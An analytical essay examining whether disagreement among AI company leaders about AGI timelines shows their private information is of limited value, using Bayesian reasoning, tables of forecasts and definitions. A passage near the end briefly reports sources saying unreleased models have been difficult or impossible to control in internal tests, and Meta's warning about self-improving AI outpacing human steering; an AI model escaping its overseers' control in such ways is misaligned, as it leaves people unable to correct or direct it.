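# What disagreement among AI company insiders shows about the value of their private knowledge

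## The disagreement and the argument drawn from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that is about as capable as a human across most kinds of mental work. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are trying to build it, and each has models, test results and plans that nobody outside has seen. Insiders are the people with access to that private information. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Ideally it is a probability distribution over years (10% by 2027, 50% by 2031 and so on), though in public most people give a range or a single date.

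Insiders give very different timelines for AGI, even though they work with new models before the public does. In January 2026 the heads of two leading labs sat on one stage and gave dates several years apart. By the autumn the president of a third company was suggesting that AGI had more or less arrived, while one of the field's pioneers, who had recently left a fourth, still held that current systems fall well short of it. One could infer that private information can't be what decides the matter, because the people who have it disagree. That inference is partly right, but it rests on several premises that could each be false, and it is easy to draw a stronger conclusion than it supports.

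### The Davos exchange

The two lab heads were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. They spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded each man of his forecast from the year before and asked whether he stood by it.

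Amodei had said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, he says this prediction will not turn out to be "that far off", and later puts AI that is better than humans at everything "maybe one to two years" away, perhaps a little longer. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans by the end of the decade. He said he was on "the same kind of timeline", and later spoke of five to ten years. Those two figures don't quite fit together, because five years from January 2026 is the end of the decade, which puts his date for even odds at the very start of his own range. He was probably speaking loosely, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact numbers. The midpoints of the two ranges are mid-2027 for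 Amodei and mid-2033 for Hassabis.

Both men also gave their reasons. Amodei's forecast relies on a feedback loop in which models become good at coding and AI research, the company uses them to build the next generation, and development speeds up. He said some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He was unsure how fast the loop would close after that, because AI cannot speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and training time. He could easily see it taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

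Hassabis called the progress remarkable but said coding and mathematics are easier to automate than most things, partly because one can check the output. Checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may take an experiment. He also thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, above all the ability to come up with a new question or theory, which he considers much harder than solving a problem someone has already posed. In a later talk the same week, reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), he gave a longer list of gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

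Amodei attributed their difference to how fast one can "close the loop on coding", and he allowed that Hassabis might be right. The two men largely agreed about the present but drew different predictions from it, and little of their disagreement depended on secrets. Amodei's main inside evidence was the engineers who no longer wrote code, and he told the whole room about them. Hassabis, whose company was already getting help from AI with coding and research, did not dispute this evidence.

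### Positions in late 2026

Some of the January positions are now out of date, and Hassabis's has changed the most. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five years he had given earlier in the year. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'* (2026), translates the new estimate as roughly 2028 or 2029. In August Hassabis had given up the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

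OpenAI went further on 3 September, when it released GPT-6 Astra and its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected the announcement to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Brockman was more cautious in his fuller remarks, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He said that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

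Astra was already public when Hassabis gave his October forecast, so lack of access to it can hardly explain why he still put AGI years away. Part of the gap surely comes from how people define AGI. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

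Anthropic's current position is harder to establish. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from November 2025, describes this as the only official timeline from an AI company that its author knew of. That period has now begun. Amodei's more recent public remarks have been about pace and control. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from September 2026, he calls the exponential rate of progress a "warning sign" and says "We need to slow down." His one-to-two-year range is almost a year old, and he may not give the same range today.

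Anthropic has since published some evidence on the point Amodei named in Davos, so outsiders can now read facts that in January only insiders would have known in any detail. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*, from late November 2026, reports that in June the company said its model Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code accepted into its codebase. The article also cites a November measure that put model iteration at twice its historical rate, and the filing for Anthropic's stock-market launch, which described the way successive generations speed each other up as a "closed loop".

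For years, the standard example of insider disagreement was Meta versus Anthropic. Meta's top scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that current methods lead to human-level AI, while Anthropic's chief executive expected human-level AI within a few years. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that large language models, the systems trained mainly on text that underlie all the leading chatbots, will never reach humanlike intelligence because they have no model of the physical world with which to predict the consequences of actions. The example needs correcting because Meta's side of it rested on LeCun alone, and he left in November 2025 to found his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

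Even before LeCun left Meta, his view was not the company's. Kahn reported that LeCun said his view had made him unpopular there, and that Meta's decision to concentrate on language models and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers contributed to his departure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was aiming at "superintelligence" throughout. So the old contrast was between a dissenter at one company and the head of another. How much LeCun could see of Meta's newest work is a separate question. EconoTimes still called him Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2026, after he had left.

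Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, now speaks for the company on AI, and the views he expresses are very different from LeCun's. In an essay of 22 November, he warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create their successors without human help, could eventually outpace people's ability to steer these systems. He did not say when this might happen. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the warning.

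The table gives the latest relevant statement found for each speaker up to the end of November 2026. For Amodei, this is his latest forecast that gives a date.

| Speaker and role at the time | When | Forecast | Target named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "Not unreasonable" to feel that it has arrived | AGI; in OpenAI's charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Franzen; Siegler |
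| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2026 | As little as 1–2 years (2027 to early 2028), possibly considerably longer | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks at whatever a person can do through a computer | Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | October 2026 | 2–3 years (2028 or 2029) | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Kanchwala |
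| Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta | 22 November 2026 | No date | Recursive self-improvement without human help | EconoTimes |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | November 2026 | No date; endorsed Wang's warning | The same as Wang | EconoTimes |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | November 2026 | No date; current systems remain well short | Genuine general intelligence | EconoTimes |

Only three of the six rows give anything like a date, and those three now span about three years, from "now" to 2029. In January, the midpoints of Amodei's and Hassabis's ranges alone were six years apart. The sharpest remaining dispute is between LeCun and nearly everyone else, over whether the current method can work at all.

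The table also contains no probabilities. In the statements above, only Hassabis attached a probability to a date (50%, in January), and he has since moved away from that estimate. Without probabilities, it is hard to say how large a disagreement is. Two people whose even-odds years are 2028 and 2030 may have probability distributions that mostly overlap.

### Priors and evidence

The following example introduces a few terms from probability theory that the argument uses. Suppose Ann and Ben share an old car and wonder whether its battery is dying. Ann thinks the chance is 50%. Ben remembers replacing the battery fairly recently, so he thinks it is 10%. These are their priors, the beliefs they hold before they see a particular piece of evidence. Then one cold morning the car is slow to start.

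How much should that move them? It depends on how likely a slow start would be in each case. Say that a dying battery produces one on 60% of cold mornings and a healthy battery on 15%. The evidence is then four times more probable if the battery is dying than if it is fine, and that ratio is the Bayes factor. The rule for updating is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Ann's odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 4 to 1, which is 80%. Ben's start at 1 to 9 and end at 4 to 9, about 31%. The final figures are their posteriors, the beliefs they hold after taking the evidence into account.

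Ann and Ben saw the same thing, agreed completely about what it meant and reasoned without error, yet they still disagree. Their estimates are now 49 percentage points apart, up from 40. The slow start was still useful to both of them, and it tripled Ben's estimate.

Now suppose a mechanic runs a test with a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of a dying battery. Starting again from their original priors, Ann would go to 99.9% and Ben to about 99.1%. Unlike the slow start, which only informed them, the test settles the question, in the sense that it brings people with different priors close to the same answer.

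People can also disagree because their Bayes factors differ. If Ben thinks this car starts slowly on every cold morning, whatever the state of its battery, his Bayes factor is 1 and he has no reason to change his estimate. He and Ann have the same evidence but interpret it differently, in that they disagree about how probable it would be under each hypothesis. The Davos exchange looks at least partly like this. Rapid progress in coding is strong evidence of imminent AGI for someone who thinks coding ability drives everything else, and weaker evidence for someone who thinks coding is a special case because its answers can be checked.

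### The argument

With those terms in hand, the inference from insider disagreement goes as follows.

1. These insiders are about equally informed.
2. They sincerely disagree about the same question.
3. If their private information settled that question, equally informed people would agree about it.
4. So their private information does not settle it, and priors or interpretation do most of the work.

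The first half of (4) follows directly from the premises. The second half also requires a process of elimination. In the Bayesian picture, a person's posterior depends on their prior, their evidence and their interpretation of that evidence. If everyone has about the same evidence, reports their view honestly and is answering the same question, then the disagreement must come from different priors or interpretations, or from a mistake in reasoning, which this simple picture leaves out.

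None of the premises is obviously true. Amodei sees Anthropic's unreleased models and Hassabis sees Google's, but neither sees the other's. The targets in the table plainly differ, and every speaker in it has a company to fund or promote. Premise (3) is the most plausible of the three, but "equally informed" is ambiguous, because two people can know the same amount without knowing the same things. If each has half of the evidence, they may disagree even though all of it together would settle the question.

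Even if the premises hold, one might draw either of two conclusions from them, one much stronger than the other. The strong conclusion is that private information is worthless for forecasting timelines. On this view, whatever insiders see has a Bayes factor close to 1 for any date, and an outsider who spent a week reading Anthropic's internal results would come away with the same forecast as before. The weak conclusion is that the outsider would learn something from that week, perhaps a lot, but would still need a prior and an interpretation of the results to arrive at a date.

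The argument supports only the weak conclusion. Premise (3) is about information that settles a question, so even if insiders' information does not do this, it could still be evidence as useful as the slow start was to Ben. The strong conclusion requires showing that insiders would make the same forecasts without their access. Disagreement among them cannot show that, because people can all change their forecasts a lot in response to good evidence and still disagree as much as before.

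Private information may also be much more useful for some questions than for others. An insider who has used the next model knows a good deal about what the public will be able to do with it in six months. Amodei's guess in January about when models would do a software engineer's job was roughly that kind of forecast. How soon such models lead to something smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields depends on how fast the loop closes. Amodei said this was really hard to predict, even with all of Anthropic's results available to him.

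## Whether the insiders are equally informed

"Equally informed" can mean at least three things, and the argument works only with the strictest meaning. Premise (1) sounds reasonable because everyone in the table runs, or recently worked at, a company that builds the same kind of system.

Two insiders are equally informed in the strict sense if they have the same evidence, meaning they have read the same test results and used the same unreleased models. The argument depends on this sense, because otherwise their disagreement could come from differences in evidence.

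In a looser sense, insiders are equally informed when they have the same amount of evidence, but each has different evidence. Disagreement between them then shows very little about the value of what they know. Suppose two researchers at different companies both start at 50% on whether AGI will arrive by 2030. One sees an internal result that is 20 times more probable if it will, and the other sees a result that is 20 times more probable if it won't. The first goes to about 95% and the second to about 5%. They disagree sharply, even though their evidence is equally strong and they would interpret any given result in the same way. If they shared their evidence, they would both go back to 50%. In other cases, sharing evidence would settle the question. For example, one person might know that a car still has its original battery, and another that the car is twelve years old. Neither fact alone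 is strong evidence that the battery is dying, but anyone who knows both can be nearly sure.

On the third meaning, insiders are equally informed if they have the same rights of access. Two executives may both be entitled to read every internal report, but if only one reads them, only that one has the evidence. People easily slip into this meaning because they can see an insider's job title but not what the insider reads. Hassabis, for example, presumably kept his access when he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, but he may now spend either more or less time looking at unreleased models.

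Amodei and Hassabis are equally informed in the second sense at best. How much this matters depends on how much private information there is. If insiders know only a little that outsiders don't, they are all close to equally informed, since nearly everything they know is public. The argument's conclusion would then be true simply because there isn't much private information to settle anything with. If insiders know a great deal that outsiders don't, people at different companies have quite different evidence, and premise (1) fails for them.

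### How far ahead insiders are

*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates how useful insiders' private information is. Shlegeris drafted the post, and the estimate is his. His median guess is that the private information he would get from a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as learning now everything he would otherwise have learned over the next 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

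Shlegeris is better informed than most outsiders. He talks to researchers at the frontier companies all the time and hears rumours and, occasionally, what sound like real leaks. Someone who only reads the news would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further ahead than he would. He leaves out the advantages of working at a company that aren't information, such as access to the newest models for one's own research.

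A more important limit is that he measures how useful the information is for making AI go well, which in practice means for safety work. He isn't asking how much it would improve a forecast of AGI. This affects which private information he counts as valuable:

- **Safety work** comes first. Employees know much more about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how the company responds. Very little is public, for instance, about how the companies shape a model's character. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of such information, while others say it made little difference.
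- **Model capabilities** come second. Insiders can use models before anyone announces them, but by May he thought companies were releasing them so quickly that staff didn't learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders.
- **Algorithms and architecture** come last. He doubts that the companies have many important secrets here, partly because models whose weights anyone can download aren't far behind the closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

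The order should be nearly the reverse for timelines. Capabilities and algorithms bear directly on when some model will match a human, while the way a company trains its model's character has little bearing on it. Shlegeris thought insiders knew only a little more than outsiders about capabilities and algorithms, so his figure for timelines might well have been lower than 2.5 months.

That would be a typical figure, though, and some secrets have been far more valuable. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months, until September 2024. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between model size and training data, and Shlegeris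 says they would have been useful for predicting AI progress. Someone forecasting AGI in early 2024 would probably have learned more from a week with o1 than from several months of ordinary news.

Insiders sometimes misjudge their own products and those of their competitors. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised the people who built it, and employees of American AI companies were mostly as surprised as anyone by how good the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was.

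Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three computer scientists who are much more sceptical about AGI, had reached a similar figure well before this. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they put the insiders' advantage at "at most a few months", which they called minor for a forecast that looks three years ahead. They gave this estimate mainly because many companies, including some that openly released their models, were close to the state of the art. They added that insiders had long hinted that outsiders would think differently if they knew what insiders knew, but that most of the whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying on the same speculation as everyone else. They make an exception for what whistleblowers revealed about OpenAI's safety processes. They also don't think that insiders' technical skill adds much, because academia has plenty of it and extrapolating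 a trend doesn't require it.

"At most" a few months is too strong, because the GPT-4 and o1 secrets lasted seven and ten months. As a typical figure, though, a few months fits what Shlegeris found. Neither estimate comes from someone with insider access, which is a weakness, although Shlegeris checked his with people who have it.

A rough calculation suggests that a few months of private information couldn't explain most of the six-year gap between Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts in January.

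Hassabis's forecast gives some idea of how far news can move a date. In the nine months to October, the midpoint of his range moved roughly four years earlier. At that rate, 2.5 months of news would move a date by a little over a year. If private evidence moved Amodei's date earlier and Hassabis's later by that much each, it would account for a little over two of the six years. This estimate is high, because it assumes that news caused all of the change in Hassabis's forecast.

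### The gap in late 2026

Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the insiders' advantage for a while by pushing companies to release models sooner, but he thought the advantage might later become much larger. If a company's AI systems sped up its own research enough to put it well ahead, it would face less pressure to release anything, and its internal models could get further ahead of its public ones. He also pointed out that someone who is two months behind has missed more when progress is faster.

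Several later events suggest that the gap has widened. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This modest amount suggests that the results came more from a better model than from an enormous computing budget.

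Then, on 24 November, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years, and that recent breakthroughs at both companies had shocked their own researchers. But Mills wrote that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

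Outsiders could be fairly well informed about the companies' best models even if those models are far ahead of the public ones. They can't use the model that wrote the 722 papers, but they can read the papers, and they learned about its abilities while it was still unreleased. Shlegeris gives a similar example from the spring, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos but published test results a month after it began using the model internally. With o1, by contrast, OpenAI kept both the model and its results secret.

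They would still lack a lot of information, because OpenAI chose what to publish. If each family of results corresponds to about one problem, OpenAI released nothing from around nine in ten of the problems. An employee could look at those failures or try the model on something other than mathematics. How much the successes show about general ability is open to interpretation, and seeing the failures would help in judging it. The anonymous sources give even less detail, since "far more powerful" can't be converted into months.

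The reported reason for the gap also differs from the one Shlegeris had in mind. He imagined one company far enough ahead that it could wait. Mills describes two rivals that both have models they aren't sure they can release safely, and reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the companies hold models back over safety, competition will narrow the gap less than it did in the spring.

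So 2.5 months is probably too low now, though it is hard to say by how much. The comparison with a three-year forecast is also out of date. Amodei's last dated forecast was one to two years, and 2.5 months is between a tenth and a fifth of that. Private information matters most for a claim like Brockman's, that AGI has more or less arrived, because the claim is about models that exist today, and only insiders can use some of them.

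### Different companies and former employees

The more private information there is, the more it matters which insiders one compares. Colleagues at the same company have the most similar evidence. Leaders of different companies are a worse comparison, and people who have left are usually the worst.

Amodei and Hassabis are in the middle group. Shlegeris says employees have access only to their own company's secrets and, like outsiders, have to wait to hear about the others. But some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Companies also publish some of their plans. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028, while warning that the date could be quite wrong, as Redwood Research noted.

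But insiders can be mistaken about what their rivals know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while working on the training method behind o1, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it. So for a time, people at OpenAI may have thought their rivals had seen the same evidence and disagreed about it, when the rivals hadn't seen it.

The main problem with former employees is that their knowledge goes out of date. If an insider's lead is about 2.5 months, someone who leaves will, on average, have lost most of it within a few months. Their circumstances also change. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was perhaps the best-known believer in scaling, the idea that making models bigger and training them on more data would keep improving them. By late 2024 he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and saying that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder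 and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues suggest that he now had to persuade investors that a company with much less money could compete. That may be right, but he had also lost access to OpenAI's results, and there had been public reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Because so much had changed at once, we can't tell from his case what changed his mind.

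### LeCun at Meta

While LeCun was still at Meta, his dispute with Zuckerberg and Wang looked like a disagreement between colleagues, and therefore a good test. He had been there for 12 years, five as founding director of its research lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2025). His title suggested that he knew as much about Meta's language models as anyone.

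In a November 2025 post on X, summarised by Blockchain News, LeCun said that he had never worked directly on any version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. About a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris made the first version, and a separate product organisation made the next three. He said his only contribution was to argue for releasing Llama 2 openly. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports him saying that he had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the first Llama came out.

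The distance grew in LeCun's last months at Meta. The company hired Wang in June 2025 to run a new lab for frontier models, and LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). The new lab had its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who worked directly with Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun responded that his job had always been long-term research and had not changed, as quoted in Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta put commercial teams first.

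So LeCun and Wang were probably not equally informed about Meta's newest language models. They may have had similar rights of access, but even that is uncertain. LeCun later said that the team had "fudged" Llama 4's published test results by using different models for different tests, but this became public almost as soon as the model came out, so he could have known it without special access.

LeCun's lack of access is at least as likely to be a result of his view as a cause of it. He had already dismissed language models, so he spent his time on systems that learn from video how the physical world works. Meta, meanwhile, filled its new lab with people who were, in LeCun's words, "completely LLM-pilled". Both sides chose which evidence to collect partly based on what they already believed. Better access probably wouldn't have changed LeCun's mind, since he objects to the whole method and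 not to the performance of a particular model, but his years at Meta can't confirm this because he didn't follow the language models closely.

He made his more recent statements as a former employee. Meta planned to release its next two models in the first half of 2026, after he had left. His new company was going to partner with Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*, but that wouldn't necessarily let him see what Wang's lab was doing.

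### Colleagues who disagree

A better test would involve people who work on the same models every day. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. But they list this among their key findings without an example, and they say that language models did most of the drafting, so the claim is weak evidence by itself.

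Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who spoke to Mills think the problem of controlling the newest models is fixable, while others doubt it and say the companies should stop training new ones. These people have been close to some of the most striking private evidence about AI so far, and they still disagree. Their disagreement is about safety, though, and her article doesn't make clear whether the people on opposite sides work at the same company or have seen the same tests.

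The clearest documented disagreement about timelines is at Anthropic. In November 2025 a Redwood Research analyst wrote that he knew of nobody at the company with timelines as short as its official forecast except Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder. He thought many of their colleagues had timelines only somewhat longer.

This is second-hand and gives no names or numbers for the colleagues. They may also have had less information than Amodei. Companies keep some projects secret from most of their own staff. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and someone like Shlegeris lacks, but the employee could still be missing a sizeable part of it. Amodei presumably knows more than most engineers about Anthropic's finances, its future computing power and the results of teams that don't talk to each other.

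Even so, this probably doesn't explain most of the difference. As evidence, Amodei stressed in Davos that AI was taking over his engineers' work, and the engineers know more about that than he does. In autumn 2025, Anthropic employees reported that Claude made them 20–40% faster, even though it was already writing a large share of their code. An engineer who noticed both could reasonably have expected the feedback loop to take longer than Amodei expected.

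The same analysis also indicates roughly how strong Anthropic's private evidence would have had to be to justify its forecast. Its author, an outsider with good contacts, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and took Anthropic to mean about 50%. Moving from 6% to 50% requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 16. If Anthropic's internal results had been that strong on any reasonable reading, many of the people who worked with those results would probably have settled on dates near Amodei's, but apparently few did.

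If most of Amodei's colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later than he did, their forecasts were still fairly close to his. The gap inside Anthropic seems to have been much smaller than the six years between his forecast and Hassabis's. Shared evidence may have brought the colleagues' forecasts closer together. Anthropic may also mostly attract people who already believed in short timelines, since it has talked about them for years.

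## Whether the forecasts concern the same thing and are sincere

Two people at Anthropic could have read every internal result and still give different dates for AGI, because they define it differently or because one of them is telling investors what they want to hear. In either case, the gap between their dates would show nothing about how useful the results are. Premise (2) rules out both possibilities by assuming that insiders sincerely disagree about the same question. That is roughly true of some of the people in the table of forecasts, but others may mostly be disagreeing about what "AGI" means.

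### What each speaker means by AGI

Amodei sets a very high standard of ability for "powerful AI" by comparing it to Nobel Prize winners. But it only has to do what a person can do through a computer, which leaves out most physical work.

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans its systems have to outperform. Sarma and colleagues point out that it also doesn't make clear which tasks count as economically valuable work or how many of them "most" is. OpenAI has also used a looser definition of AGI, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Constantin quotes Brockman saying of Astra, "I think we're there." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. But Brockman left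 users to decide whether Astra qualifies, which makes sense only if the answer depends on what each of them means by AGI.

Hassabis's standard is the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he regards high scores on the industry's standard tests as optimisation for narrow tasks. His proposed alternative, the "Einstein test", exists in at least two versions. The version described earlier has a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity as the goal. In 程's version, the cutoff is 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect.

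The version with the later cutoff is easier, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was his starting point for general relativity. Both versions compare the system with one of the best scientists who ever lived, and nearly every human would fail them. They would also be hard to run. Someone would have to train a new model only on old texts, which is far less text than current models learn from, and if the model failed, it would be hard to tell whether it lacked ability or data.

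LeCun objects to the term "AGI". In a talk he gave while at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that his group preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", the name he later gave his company. The Decoder reported that he has since called general intelligence "complete BS" and that Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". LeCun also co-wrote a 2026 paper proposing to drop the term, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

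Even so, LeCun has given a rough date for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues quote him saying in October 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. That is very roughly 2028 to 2034 or later, which overlaps with the 2031 to 2036 range Hassabis gave in January 2026. LeCun's reputation as the extreme sceptic comes much more from his view that language models can't get there than from his date. Hassabis wasn't so far from him on the state of the technology either when he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI in January (Fortune, 2026).

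| Target | Human standard | Range of work | Original discoveries needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, and anything a person can do through a computer | Probably, since Nobel laureates make them |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, level unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Probably not, since few jobs require them |
| Hassabis's AGI | Einstein, if one applies his test | The full range of cognitive abilities | Yes |
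| LeCun's human-level AI | Humans, whose abilities he considers specialised | Includes understanding the physical world, remembering and planning | Unclear |

A system that could do the work of accountants, programmers and lawyers but never came up with a new theory might satisfy OpenAI's charter, but it would fail the Einstein test. So Brockman and Hassabis could agree about nearly everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers needn't change Hassabis's mind, because OpenAI gave the model the problems, and he thinks posing a good question is much harder than answering one.

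Definitions explain much less of the gap between Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei's target, AI that beats Nobel laureates in most fields, would need something like the originality that Hassabis says AI still lacks. That target is nearly as hard to reach as Hassabis's, yet Amodei gave the earlier date.

The clearest case of forecasts that differ only because people define AGI differently is inside Google. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas had argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He defines AGI by generality rather than level of ability, so the first large language models count even though they were not very good, while a pocket calculator,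 which is superhuman at a narrow task, does not. One Google executive therefore puts AGI in about 2023 and another in 2028 or 2029, and no internal test result could reconcile those dates.

### The same expectations with different dates

Suppose Carol and Dan agree exactly about what AI will be able to do, and when:

- In 2027, it can do nearly all of a software engineer's job.
- In 2028, it can do most office jobs.
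- In 2031, it comes up with a scientific theory that ranks with the best human work.
- In 2033, it can do every job, including surgery and plumbing.

Carol and Dan expect the same developments in AI, but Carol calls the 2028 milestone AGI and Dan reserves the word for the one in 2033. If a journalist asks them when AGI will arrive, their answers will be five years apart, and the article will probably call Carol an optimist and Dan a sceptic, even though they disagree only about what the word means.

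Now suppose a company shows them a secret model, and it impresses them so much that they both move every milestone a year earlier. Carol now says 2027 and Dan says 2032. The private information was valuable and they interpreted it the same way, but their dates are still five years apart. Carol and Dan had no disagreement for the model to settle, though someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that it had failed to settle one.

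The same confusion can also hide a real disagreement. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, which sounds like the forecast Hassabis gave in October 2026. But Kanchwala notes that their definitions differ and that agreement on a number doesn't make it right. The forecasts were also made 21 months apart, so the same number of years gives a later date for Hassabis.

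### Earliest, likeliest and even-odds dates

Speakers can also give different dates for the same target because they pick different points in a probability distribution. Here is an invented forecast by one person at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
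| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 27% | 82% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | 100% |

A forecaster can truthfully say that AGI "could come as early as 2027" while thinking that 2028 is the most likely single year. The same forecaster's median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, can fall in 2030, and the date by which it is 90% likely to have arrived can fall in the 2040s. The dates spread out because AGI can't arrive in the past but might take a very long time, so the distribution has a long tail only on the later side.

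Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance could have written that, but many journalists, as well as Sarma and colleagues, have treated it as his timeline. He has since said he is 90% confident that AI will match human cognition within ten years and has a "hunch" that it could take one or two, according to Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, an undated compilation of statements by AI leaders. Those two statements fit a distribution shaped like the one in the table, whose median would probably be somewhat later than the hunch, perhaps two to four years away.

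The six-year gap between Amodei and Hassabis at Davos came from the midpoints of their ranges. Hassabis gave even odds by the end of 2030, and Amodei's median may have been between 2028 and 2030, so their medians were perhaps one to three years apart. This estimate is rough because it relies on a secondhand summary of Amodei's view and because Hassabis's 50% didn't fit well with his own range of five to ten years.

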